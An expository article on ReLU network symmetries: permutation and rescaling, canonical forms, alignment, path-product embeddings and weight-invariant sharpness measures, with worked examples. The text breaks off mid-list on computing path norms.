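# Describing the function of a ReLU network independently of its weights

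## Why one function has many sets of weights

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, this function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. From here on, "weights" includes the biases.

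Infinitely many sets of weights give a ReLU network exactly the same output for every input. These sets differ in their individual entries, their overall size and the values they produce at the hidden neurons, so an analysis of those numbers may pick up features of one particular set of weights rather than of the function. Researchers have proposed several descriptions to avoid this problem: weights put into a standard scale and order, products of weights along the paths through the network, the places where the function bends and how sharply it bends there, the inputs that activate each neuron, and the formula that holds near a given input.

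### The network and its realised function

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Starting from the input h₀ = x, hidden layer k of a ReLU network computes hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with the maximum taken entry by entry. The output layer is an affine map without the maximum. The number of layers and their sizes make up the architecture. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses the standard terms "realised function" for the input-output map that a set of weights computes and "fiber" for the set of all weights in one architecture that realise the same function.

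Take a small example, network A, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 2·max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) − max(0, x₂)

Neuron 1 has incoming weights (3, 4), bias −5 and output weight 2. Neuron 2 has incoming weights (0, 1), bias 0 and output weight −1. The output bias is 0, which brings the total to nine parameters. At x = (1, 1), neuron 1 gives 2 and neuron 2 gives 1, so f = 2·2 − 1·1 = 3.

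A ReLU network's function is continuous because it is a composition of affine maps and max(0, z), which are all continuous. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a short proof that the function is also piecewise affine. The proof fixes an activation pattern, which lists each neuron as on (its sum is positive) or off. In the first hidden layer, each sum is affine in x, so fixing a neuron's state normally confines x to a half-space. Where these half-spaces overlap, the layer's outputs are affine in x, because a neuron outputs its sum if it is on and zero if it is off. The next layer's sums are then affine in x, and the argument repeats up to the output. Each activation pattern therefore has a convex set of inputs on which the whole network is one affine map. With s hidden neurons, there are at most 2ˢ patterns.

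Network A reaches that limit of four:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 5, x₂ > 0 | on | on | 6x₁ + 7x₂ − 10 |
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 5, x₂ ≤ 0 | on | off | 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10 |
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 5, x₂ > 0 | off | on | −x₂ |
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 5, x₂ ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 |

Here the four patterns match four linear regions. A linear region is a maximal connected piece of input space on which the realised function is affine. Patterns and linear regions do not always match, because patterns depend on the weights, while linear regions depend only on the function. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu give an extreme case with six hidden neurons in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, two neurons can produce x, two more can produce y, and the last two can subtract x + y. The output is then zero everywhere, so there is a single linear region,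 even though every neuron is active for some inputs and inactive for others.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. For one small network in the paper, which computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), counting activation patterns gives seven regions, counting connected affine pieces gives three, and other definitions give four or five.

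### Permutation and rescaling

Two kinds of change to the weights never alter the function. One is permutation, which reorders the neurons of a hidden layer while keeping each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights with it. The function stays the same because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order.

The other is rescaling, and it rests on one property of the ReLU. For any c > 0,

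max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z).

If z is positive, both sides equal cz; if not, both are zero. The identity fails for negative c, as z = 1 and c = −1 show (0 on the left, −1 on the right). Now take a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v. Multiply w and b by c and divide v by c. Its contribution to the next layer becomes

(v/c)·max(0, c(w·x + b)) = (v/c)·c·max(0, w·x + b) = v·max(0, w·x + b),

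which is what it was before. In a deeper network the outgoing weights of one layer are incoming weights of the next, so the correction takes place there and nothing further on has to change. Permutation works for any activation function that the neurons of a layer share. Rescaling needs the identity above, and smooth functions such as tanh do not satisfy it.

Apply both changes to network A. Multiply neuron 1 by 2, which gives incoming weights (6, 8), bias −10 and output weight 1. Multiply neuron 2 by one half, which gives incoming weights (0, 0.5) and output weight −2. Then swap the two neurons. Call the new set of weights A′:

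f(x) = −2·max(0, 0.5x₂) + max(0, 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10)

At x = (1, 1), the hidden neurons give 0.5 and 4 in A′, compared with 2 and 1 in A, but the output is still f = −1 + 4 = 3. The two lists of nine numbers match position by position only in the output bias.

In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) count the ways to change a network's weights without changing the function: one free scale factor for each hidden neuron and d! orderings for a layer of d neurons. Network A has two scale factors and two orderings. Subtracting the two scale factors from its nine parameters leaves seven degrees of freedom for the function. A single hidden layer of 128 neurons has 128 continuous scale factors and 128! orderings, about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵.

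Deng and colleagues also prove that, when every hidden layer has at least two neurons, any map on the whole weight space that preserves the function for every choice of weights must combine a fixed permutation with positive rescalings, provided the map is smooth enough that its Taylor series at any one point determines it completely. The theorem does not rule out further equivalents that exist only at particular weights. Some networks do have these, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) defines them as hidden symmetries. Other architectures allow other changes to the weights that preserve the function. In a transformer, for example, an invertible matrix in the query weights of an attention layer can cancel against one in the key weights.

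### A case from the study of generalisation

Training searches for weights that minimise a loss, a number that measures the errors on the training examples. According to a long-standing conjecture, flat minima, around which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, generalise better to new data than sharp ones. A common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

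In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) took a network with one hidden layer, multiplied its first-layer weights by α > 0 and divided its second-layer weights by α. This leaves the function and the loss unchanged, but it multiplies the first-layer block of the loss's Hessian by 1/α² and the second-layer block by α². If the first-layer block has a positive diagonal entry γ, that entry becomes γ/α², which grows without bound as α approaches zero. If the positive entry is in the second-layer block, it grows without bound as α increases. So every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an arbitrarily sharp equivalent that generalises equally well, because it is the same function.

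Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 1) with target 3, and the loss is the squared error. Network A has zero error on this example, so its Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue, the sharpness, equal to twice the squared length of the gradient of f with respect to the nine weights. For A, that gradient has entries 2 and 1 (output weights), 1 (output bias), 2, 2, 2 (neuron 1) and −1, −1, −1 (neuron 2). Their squares add up to 21, so the sharpness is 42. For A′, the sum is 32.25 and the sharpness is 64.5. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of neuron 1 in A by 10, and reducing its output weight to 0.2, raises the sharpness to about 810.

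Dinh and colleagues found similar problems with two other definitions. If flatness means the volume of the connected region of low loss around a minimum, every minimum they consider is infinitely flat. If sharpness means the worst loss within a distance ε, one can shrink the first layer to length ε, and a step of that size can then set the layer to zero, leaving a constant function. They could not produce the same failure for a version that searches only a random subspace. They disputed the definitions, not the observation that flatter minima had often generalised better in experiments.

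Later work has mostly repaired the measures. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, multiply each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the corresponding weight. This cancels the scale factors, so the measure is 436 for both A and A′ in the example above. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) replaces the ordinary geometry of weight space with one based on Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output distribution responds to each weight.

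Invariance alone does not make a measure informative, though. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats it as necessary but not sufficient, since invariant quantities vary widely in how well they track generalisation. Cheng and colleagues call it only desirable. In their experiments, the norm of the weights could help to explain generalisation among networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, even though rescaling changes the norm. This is probably because weight decay pushes each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights towards a balance, which removes much of the freedom to rescale them. Even so, a complexity measure they computed from the network's outputs held up across more settings than the measures computed from weights.

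Petzka and colleagues conclude that if a property depends only on the function, any formula for it in terms of weights must give the same value for every set of weights that realises that function. Otherwise, the property is ill-defined.

### Four tests and three aims

A description of a network's function should first be invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the weights change but the function does not. Any claim of invariance needs to include the set of changes it covers, because invariance under permutation and rescaling is weaker than invariance under every change that preserves the function. The description should also be complete, so that different functions always receive different descriptions. Finally, it should be computable for networks of realistic size, and stable, so that a small change in the network makes only a small change in the description.

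The number of linear regions is a good test case. It depends only on the function, so it is invariant in the strongest sense. It is far from complete, because changing the output weight of neuron 1 in network A from 2 to 3 changes the function but still leaves four regions. It is also hard to compute. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no polynomial-time algorithm can count the regions exactly, even for networks with one hidden layer. Finally, the number is unstable. Changing the output weight of neuron 2 from −0.001 to 0 reduces it from four to two, though the two functions barely differ near the origin.

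The literature mixes three tools for comparing networks: invariants, canonical forms and distances. Which one is needed depends on the purpose. An invariant is a quantity that equivalent weights share, and it can be useful even if some inequivalent weights share it too. A canonical form is the one representative that a fixed rule picks from each class of equivalent weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying idea as a quotient space, in which each class shrinks to a single point. A distance measures how far apart two networks are. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) explains that a canonical form can show whether two models are essentially the same, but that ranking models that differ, or following one through training, requires a distance.

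Subtracting canonical forms is an unreliable way to measure the distance between two networks, because nearly identical networks can have very different canonical forms. Suppose the rule sorts neurons by their first incoming weight, and two neurons have 0.50 and 0.51 there. A tiny adjustment can swap the two neurons and change the list substantially. Kutomanov considers this instability the main drawback of existing ways of ordering neurons. Close functions can also have very different weights. One of Lindsey's examples is max(0, x + m) − m, which equals x wherever x ≥ −m. On the interval from −10 to 10, m = 10 and m = 1,000 give the same outputs, although the biases differ by 990.

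### The same function on which inputs?

The last example depends on which inputs are considered, which the phrase "same function" doesn't specify. Deng and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to an input domain. On the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 0.5, the sum into neuron 1 of network A never exceeds −1.5, so the neuron stays off and changing its output weight from 2 to 200 has no effect. Over the whole plane, the two networks compute very different functions.

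Requiring agreement only on a finite sample of data allows still more sets of weights. If the sample holds only the point (1, 1), neuron 1 can be replaced by a neuron with incoming weights (4, 0), bias 0 and output weight 1, and the output is still 4 − 1 = 3. At (2, 1), however, the original gives 9 and the replacement gives 7. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) adds a looser notion, in which only the average over a distribution of inputs has to agree, so two networks can agree in this sense while differing at almost every input. Agreement on all inputs implies agreement on any region, sample or average, but none of these implies agreement on all inputs.

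Theorems about weights usually require a domain that includes a region with some volume. The uniqueness result of Deng and colleagues, for example, assumes that the domain contains an open ball. Methods that run on real networks usually use only a sample of inputs, so two networks that such a method cannot distinguish may still compute different functions. A test over all inputs would distinguish even networks that differ only where no data ever falls.

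## Normalised weights: fixing the scale and order of neurons

The most direct way to remove the freedom to rescale and permute neurons is to rescale every hidden neuron to a standard size, then list the neurons of each layer in a standard order. The result is still a set of weights for the same architecture, so it determines the function completely.

### Fixing the scale

Kutomanov gives the usual procedure, which starts at the first hidden layer:

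1. For each neuron, compute ρ, the Euclidean length of its incoming weights w, leaving out the bias b.
2. Replace w by w/ρ and b by b/ρ.
3. Multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by ρ.
4. Go on to the next hidden layer, using the weights as step 3 has changed them. Stop before the output layer.

Steps 2 and 3 together are a rescaling with c = 1/ρ, so the function stays the same. In network A, neuron 1 has ρ = √(3² + 4²) = 5 and neuron 2 has ρ = 1, which gives

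f(x) = 10·max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₂).

At x = (1, 1) this is 10·0.4 − 1 = 3, as before. In A′ the lengths are 0.5 and 10, and the procedure produces the same two neurons in the opposite order. This works for any earlier rescaling, because if w and b are multiplied by c and the outgoing weights are divided by c, then ρ is also multiplied by c, and c cancels in both places. Conversely, two networks with the same normalised weights are rescalings of each other, because each is a rescaling of their shared form. Apart from rounding, the step is exact, and takes one pass through the weights.

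The layers have to be normalised in order, starting with the first, because the length of a neuron's incoming weights depends on the scale of the neurons feeding it. Suppose A's two hidden neurons feed a neuron in a second hidden layer, with incoming weights (2, −1), of length 2.24, and bias −2. If neuron 1's output were ten times as large, the weights would have to be (0.2, −1), of length 1.02, to compute the same function. Once the first layer is in normal form, the weights are (10, −1) in both cases, with length √101, or about 10.05.

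The output weights keep their scale because no later layer can compensate for a change. For classifiers, *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (Erdogan, 2025) also scales the output weights to a fixed length. This changes the outputs, and therefore the realised function, but the predicted class, which is the one with the largest output, stays the same if the output biases are scaled by the same factor.

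A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero can't be normalised by dividing by their length, which is zero. It outputs the constant max(0, b), and Kutomanov leaves it unchanged, so its scale is not fixed. For example, a bias of 2 with an outgoing weight of 3 and a bias of 1 with an outgoing weight of 6 both add 6 to a sum in the next layer. Moving the 6 into the next layer's bias and setting the neuron's own bias and outgoing weights to zero can remove this ambiguity.

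### What the normalised numbers mean

A neuron in the first layer switches on or off across the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, which is a line when there are two inputs. When w has length one, it is the unit normal pointing to the side where the neuron is on, and w·x + b is the signed distance of x from the hyperplane. At the origin this distance equals b, the signed offset, so a positive b means that the origin is on the "on" side. (Kutomanov states the two signs the other way round.) Neuron 1 of network A has offset −1, so the origin is on the "off" side, at distance 1 from the line. The point (1, 1) is on the "on" side, at distance 0.4.

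In deeper layers, the normal and the offset refer to that layer's inputs, so only the first layer's normalised numbers can be read as facts about the network's inputs. The second-layer neuron above has normalised weights (0.995, −0.100) and offset −0.199. Its boundary is a straight line in the plane of the two hidden outputs, 0.199 from the point where both are zero. In the plane of x₁ and x₂, the same boundary is the set where A's function equals 2. It consists of two half-lines that meet at (2, 0): 6x₁ + 7x₂ = 12 above the x₁-axis and 6x₁ + 8x₂ = 12 below it. The boundary in this plane is about 1.30 from the origin. The offset also depends on whether the first layer is normalised. If it were not, the same boundary would have offset −2/2.24, or −0.894.

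### Balancing instead of normalising

Dividing by the length of the incoming weights moves all of a neuron's size into its outgoing weights, while balancing splits the size equally between the two. If the incoming weights have length p and the outgoing weights have length q, balancing multiplies the incoming weights and bias by √(q/p) and divides the outgoing weights by the same factor. Both lengths become √(pq). Rescaling the neuron doesn't change this value, because it multiplies p and divides q by the same factor.

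| Version | Neuron 1: incoming; bias; outgoing | Neuron 2: incoming; bias; outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4); −5; 2 | (0, 1); 0; −1 |
| A′ | (6, 8); −10; 1 | (0, 0.5); 0; −2 |
| Normalised | (0.6, 0.8); −1; 10 | (0, 1); 0; −1 |
| Balanced | (1.90, 2.53); −3.16; 3.16 | (0, 1); 0; −1 |

A balanced neuron has the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling allows, since c²p² + q²/c² is smallest when c² = q/p. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it pushes neurons towards balance. A network trained with weight decay therefore tends to be closer to its balanced form than to its normalised one.

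With several hidden layers, one pass of balancing is not enough, because balancing a layer changes the incoming lengths of the next layer and the outgoing lengths of the previous one. Repeated passes converge. The sum of squares is a convex function of the logarithms of the scale factors, and it has exactly one minimum if every hidden neuron lies on a path of non-zero weights from an input to an output. Balancing reaches the minimum only in the limit, whereas normalisation takes one pass.

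Balancing does, however, work better than normalisation for neurons that contribute almost nothing to the output. For example, two networks might each have one hidden neuron with zero bias and outgoing weight 1, with incoming weights (0.001, 0) in the first network and (0, 0.001) in the second. Both outputs are close to zero on inputs of moderate size. Normalisation turns the incoming weights into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart, while balancing turns them into (0.032, 0) and (0, 0.032), which are 0.045 apart.

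### Fixing the order by sorting

Normalisation leaves A and A′ with the same neurons in opposite orders. Sorting both lists by the same rule makes them identical. Lexicographic sorting compares the first incoming weights and uses the later entries to break ties. It puts neuron 2 first, because 0 is less than 0.6. Sorting by offset would also work, and it puts neuron 1 first, because −1 is less than 0.

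Here too, the scale has to be fixed before the neurons are sorted. If two neurons have raw biases 1 and 2, multiplying the first neuron by 3 reverses their order. In a deep network, lexicographic sorting also has to go layer by layer from the input, because reordering one layer rearranges the entries in every row of the next layer's weight matrix.

Sorting is fast, and it is exact as long as no two neurons tie. Normalising and sorting together therefore give a canonical form for permutation and rescaling, although hidden symmetries can still leave one function with several such forms. The weakness is still instability, and the jump can be large. Suppose a layer has two neurons with incoming weights

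(0.600, 0.800) and (0.601, −0.799),

in sorted order. Now turn the first row slightly, to (0.602, 0.798), so that each entry moves by 0.002. The first row now belongs second, and the sorted list becomes (0.601, −0.799), (0.602, 0.798). The second entry in each position has changed by about 1.6, so the list as a whole has moved by about 2.3, roughly 800 times as far as the weights themselves. The function has hardly changed. Sorting by offset only moves the problem to neurons with similar offsets, and, as Kutomanov points out, it also ignores the directions of the hyperplanes.

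### Aligning to a reference network

Another approach chooses one network as a reference and reorders the neurons of every other network to match it as closely as possible. The best-known method is Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa introduced in 2023. Han and colleagues describe its original purpose as merging independently trained models. Averaging the weights of two networks makes little sense if neuron 5 in one has the same function as neuron 12 in the other.

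The weight-matching version searches for the permutations that maximise the inner product between the reference weights and the reordered weights. If normalised A is the reference, its two neurons are (0.6, 0.8, −1, 10) and (0, 1, 0, −1), where each vector lists the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight. Normalised A′ has the same two vectors in reverse order. Keeping that order gives an inner product of −9.2 − 9.2 = −18.4, while swapping them gives 102 + 2 = 104, so the method swaps them.

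With one hidden layer, this is a linear assignment problem, which means pairing the items of two lists to maximise the total score. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in polynomial time. With more hidden layers, the best order for one layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. Git Re-Basin then improves the order of one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) explains that this solves the joint problem only approximately. Two orderings of the same network can therefore lead to different answers, in which case the result is not strictly a canonical form. Other versions of alignment match neurons by their activations on data.

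Erdogan first aligns each network to a reference and then normalises it, and notes that this removes scaling exactly but permutation only approximately. With weight matching, normalising first would be safer, because the matching score depends on the scale of the neurons, so two networks that differ only by a rescaling can be given different orders. Suppose the reference neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and equal outgoing weights, and the network to be aligned has incoming weights (2, 1) and (4, 2.5). Leaving out the outgoing weights, which contribute equally to both orders, the score is 4.5 without swapping the neurons and 5 with swapping, so they are swapped. If the second neuron's incoming weights are halved and its outgoing weight is doubled, the scores become 3.25 and 3, and the neurons keep their original order.

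Both works use alignment to prepare training data for flow models, which learn to turn random noise into new samples, in this case complete sets of weights. Gupta and colleagues trained 100 networks from separate random starts for each task and compared flow models trained on aligned and unaligned weights. When the flow model had 64 hidden units, the handwritten-digit classifiers it generated averaged 57.8% accuracy with alignment and 25.5% without it. With 512 hidden units, both averages were 96.2%. A large enough flow model could evidently handle the different neuron orders without alignment, so alignment mainly reduced the capacity the model needed.

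### Why every canonical order must jump

No rule for ordering neurons can avoid the instability of sorting. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, consider lists of n points with d coordinates each. A canonical form here returns the points in one standard order, whatever order they came in. When d = 1, ordinary sorting is a continuous canonical form, because two numbers swap places only when they are equal, so the list does not jump. When n and d are both greater than 1, no continuous canonical form exists. This applies to any layer with more than one neuron, because each neuron has at least three numbers: an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight.

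A small family of networks shows the reason. For a unit vector w in the plane, let

f(x) = max(0, w·x) + max(0, −w·x) = |w·x|.

The incoming weights of the two neurons are w and −w. As w turns through 180 degrees, the two rows never meet, so in a list that varies continuously, the row that starts first stays first. After the half-turn, w has become −w and the function is the same as at the start, but the two rows have exchanged positions in the list. The same network therefore has two different lists, which a canonical form does not allow. Sorting works when d = 1 because two numbers on a line cannot trade places without meeting.

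Every row in this example already has length one, so normalising the weights first does not help. Alignment does not help either, because matching to a fixed reference, even when solved exactly, must jump at some networks where two permutations score equally well.

The general theorem of Dym and colleagues covers any finite group of symmetries, provided the points with no symmetry of their own form a connected set. It also rules out the partial remedy of averaging a quantity with equal weight over a few selected orders, a method known as a frame, instead of evaluating it on one canonical order. For permutations with n and d above 1, such an average preserves continuity only if it includes all n! orders.

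### Weighted averages over several orders

Unequal weights make it possible to average over far fewer terms. The weighted frame of Dym and colleagues starts from several fixed directions a₁, …, aₘ. For each direction aᵢ, it sorts the rows by their inner product with aᵢ and records the smallest gap between any two of the resulting numbers. It then evaluates the quantity of interest on each of the m sorted lists and averages the results with weights proportional to the gaps. When two rows tie along a direction, that direction has weight zero, so swapping the two rows in its list does not affect the average.

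The two coordinate axes are enough for the unstable pair of rows above. The rows differ by 0.001 along the first axis and 1.599 along the second, so the two sorted lists have weights of about 0.06% and 99.94%. Turning the first row to (0.602, 0.798) still reverses the order along the first axis, but that order accounts for only about 0.06% of the average.

For n distinct rows with d entries each, almost any choice of (n − 1)d directions is enough. A layer of 128 neurons with four numbers each needs 508 orders, instead of the 128! orders in a full average. If rows may coincide, all the gaps can be zero and this construction fails. Dym and colleagues handle that case by averaging over every possible sorting direction. This can require up to about n²⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ orders, which is impractical for neurons with many inputs unless one samples directions at random.

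The result is one or more stable numbers, not a stable set of weights. Averaging the lists themselves would not produce such a set. If the orders (u, v) and (v, u) were averaged equally, both neurons would become (u + v)/2, and the network would generally compute a different function.

Dym and colleagues tested how much discontinuity matters in practice on images of digits, which they converted into unordered sets of 100 points in the plane. A classifier that did nothing to handle order reached 25.5% accuracy. Sorting the points by their first coordinate raised this to 85.6%, and the weighted frames reached 88.4% and 88.7% with 25 sampled orders per test image. With only one sampled order, the frames did worse than sorting, at about 75%. The experiment used points rather than neurons, but it suggests that sorting can work far better than ignoring order, even when the sorted order is unstable.

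### Ties in networks that read weights

Weight-space networks take the weights of another network as their input, for example to predict its accuracy. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) use a canonical order of neurons to work out what such networks can compute. Their canonical ordering map sorts the neurons of each hidden layer by bias and rearranges the weights to match. They prove that this map is continuous wherever no two biases in the same hidden layer are equal.

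This does not contradict the impossibility theorem. Removing the ties cuts the weight space into separate pieces, one for each order of the biases, so the connectedness condition no longer holds. The order is fixed within each piece, and the jumps remain at the ties between pieces. Dayan and colleagues therefore state their results for closed and bounded sets of weights without ties, which keeps all the gaps between biases above some minimum. On such a set, weight-space networks that respect permutations can approximate any continuous quantity that permutation leaves unchanged. If ties are allowed, these networks cannot approximate some of those quantities, but they can still approximate every continuous quantity that depends only on the realised function.

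Exact ties between biases are rare at ordinary precision. Dayan and colleagues checked 60,000 small networks, each trained to reproduce one image of a digit, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. These networks used sine activations instead of ReLUs, but permutation works the same way. At full precision, none had a tie. When they rounded the biases to fewer bits, the share of networks without ties fell to 98% at 16 bits, 73% at 12 bits and 0.6% at 8 bits. The share drops because the 32 biases in a layer form 496 pairs, while 8 bits allow only 256 values. The networks still reproduced their images recognisably at 8 bits.

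Dayan and colleagues also allow sorting by the size of each neuron's incoming weights, using several norms. At 8 bits, about 80% of the networks had no ties under at least one of the six keys they tried. One of these keys, the Euclidean length, cannot order the neurons after the normalisation described above, because every neuron then has length one. The map also compares raw biases and ignores rescaling, so a ReLU network's weights must be normalised before the map is applied.

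Many weight-space networks avoid choosing an order by treating a layer's neurons as an unordered set and combining them through sums or averages, which are continuous and do not depend on order. A recent example, the encoder in *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026), works out from a network's code which weights have to move together when neurons change places, then applies the same operations to every neuron. On networks that each store one image of a digit, it identified the digit from the weights with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. It handles only permutation, so a rescaled copy of a ReLU network can still produce a different result unless the weights are normalised first.

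## Products of weights along paths

Normalising picks a standard scale for each neuron. Multiplying the weights along each path through the network instead removes the scale, because every neuron's scale factor cancels in the product.

Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An embedding of ReLU networks and an analysis of their identifiability*, collect these products in a vector Φ(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and biases. Later work calls this vector the path-lifting. It has one coordinate for each path from an input or a bias to an output. The coordinate of a path that starts at an input is the product of the weights on its connections. If the path starts at a neuron's bias, the coordinate is that bias times the weights on the connections from the neuron onwards. An output bias counts as a path by itself.

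Rescaling a hidden neuron by c does not change the product along any path. A path through the neuron contains one outgoing weight v and one parameter u, which is either an incoming weight or the neuron's bias. After rescaling, their product is (cu)(v/c) = uv. A path that avoids the neuron contains none of the rescaled parameters.

Network A has seven paths, shown here beside the corresponding paths in its rescaled and reordered copy A′:

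| Path to the output | A | A′ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, neuron 1 | 3·2 = 6 | 6·1 = 6 |
| x₂, neuron 1 | 4·2 = 8 | 8·1 = 8 |
| bias of neuron 1 | −5·2 = −10 | −10·1 = −10 |
| x₁, neuron 2 | 0·(−1) = 0 | 0·(−2) = 0 |
| x₂, neuron 2 | 1·(−1) = −1 | 0.5·(−2) = −1 |
| bias of neuron 2 | 0·(−1) = 0 | 0·(−2) = 0 |
| output bias | 0 | 0 |

Taking products along paths reduces the nine parameters of A to seven numbers, as many as its degrees of freedom. The two counts are equal for any network with one hidden layer and one output. Networks with more hidden layers or outputs have far more paths than degrees of freedom.

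### Recovering the output

To get an output from the path products, add up the paths that are on at the input x:

f(x) = Σₚ aₚ(x)·Φₚ·xₚ

Here xₚ is the input coordinate where path p starts, or 1 if the path starts at a bias. The path activation aₚ(x) is 1 if every hidden neuron on the path is on at x, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the layers gives the formula, and each nonzero term corresponds to one path.

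At (1, 1) both neurons of A are on, and the sum is 6 + 8 − 10 − 1 = 3. At (2, 0) only neuron 1 is on, and the sum is 6·2 + 8·0 − 10 = 2. The path products give more detail than the slopes of the function, because a slope can be a sum of several products. Where both neurons are on, for example, the slope of f in the x₂ direction is 7, the sum of the products 8 and −1.

For a fixed activation pattern, the output is linear in Φ but not in the weights. If the first incoming weight of neuron 1 rises from 3 to 3.1 and its output weight from 2 to 2.1, the output at (1, 1) rises from 3 to 3.41. Adding the separate effects of the two weight changes gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which omits the 0.01 that comes from changing both at once. The three path products through neuron 1 change by 0.51, 0.4 and −0.5, which add up to exactly 0.41. Stock and Gribonval prove that the changes in Φ give the exact change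 in output for networks of any depth, provided the weight changes are small enough and x does not lie on the boundary of a hidden neuron.

### Order, signs and hidden symmetries

Permuting the neurons still changes Φ because it reorders the paths. For A′, Φ lists the three products of neuron 2 first. With one hidden layer, one could sort these groups of products, but the list would then jump as a sorted list of weights does.

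The path products also leave out which neurons are on. Reverse the signs of all the weights of neuron 1 in A, so that it has incoming weights (−3, −4), bias 5 and output weight −2. The products are still 6, 8 and −10, because each contains two reversed signs. The function, however, is now

−2·max(0, −3x₁ − 4x₂ + 5) − max(0, x₂),

which equals −1 at (1, 1) instead of 3. This is a rescaling by c = −1. It cancels in the products just as a positive factor does, but the ReLU does not allow it. In a network with H hidden neurons and no zero weights, one Φ is therefore compatible with 2ᴴ choices of sign.

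Adding the signs of the weights removes this ambiguity. Stock and Gribonval prove that two networks with the same Φ and the same weight signs are rescalings of each other, provided that every hidden neuron in one of them has at least one non-zero incoming weight and one non-zero outgoing weight. Φ and the weight signs also determine the signs of the biases. For example, neuron 1 of A has products 6, 8 and −10, so if its output weight is a positive number v, its incoming weights are 6/v and 8/v and its bias is −10/v. Setting v = 2 gives the neuron in A, and v = 1 gives the neuron in A′.

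For deeper networks, the argument takes the logarithm of the ratio between each non-zero weight's values in the two networks. Since the path products agree, these logarithms add up to zero along every path of non-zero weights from an input to an output. Any two routes from the inputs to the same neuron must then have the same sum, because the same continuation to an output brings both totals to zero. That common sum is the logarithm of the neuron's scale factor. The proviso is needed for cases such as a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Every product through that neuron is zero, so its incoming weights do not affect Φ.

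Φ and the signs together therefore determine the function, but one function can still have many different Φ. Stock and Gribonval's example is

x = max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x) + t,

which holds for every t. The path products are 1 and −t for each hidden neuron, and t for the output bias. As t grows, the products grow without limit while the function stays the same. Φ is invariant under rescaling, but not under hidden symmetries.

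### The number of paths

A network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs is a modest classifier for images of digits. Its parameters number

(784·300 + 300) + (300·100 + 100) + (100·10 + 10) = 266,610.

Each path from an input passes through one neuron in every layer, so there are 784·300·100·10 = 235,200,000 such paths. Another 300,000 paths start at biases in the first hidden layer, 1,000 at biases in the second and 10 at output biases. The total is 235,501,010, about 883 times the number of parameters. ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers and about 12 million parameters, has about 10⁵³ paths according to *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026), so no computer could store a vector with one entry per path.

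Most of these coordinates are redundant. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *G-SGD*, give the example of a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs. If the incoming weights are w₁ and w₂ and the outgoing weights are w₃ and w₄, the path products are w₁w₃, w₁w₄, w₂w₃ and w₂w₄. The first three determine the last, which equals the second times the third, divided by the first. When no weight is zero, the number of independent products is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. Meng and colleagues leave out the biases, but the same formula works with them included, and gives 266,610 − 400 = 266,210 for the digit classifier. Given such a set of independent products, the sign of one suitably chosen weight per hidden neuron determines the signs of all the other weights.

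Normalised weights carry the same information in 266,610 numbers, so there is little reason to store a network as the full vector Φ. But Φ is more stable when a neuron contributes almost nothing, because every path product is a polynomial in the weights and so changes continuously with them. The two almost silent neurons that were 1.41 apart after normalisation have path products only 0.0014 apart.

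### Path norms in one forward pass

Many uses of Φ need only its size. The L¹ path norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the path products. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, prove that one can compute it without listing any paths:

1. Replace every weight and bias by its absolute value.
2. Feed in an input whose coordinates are all 1.
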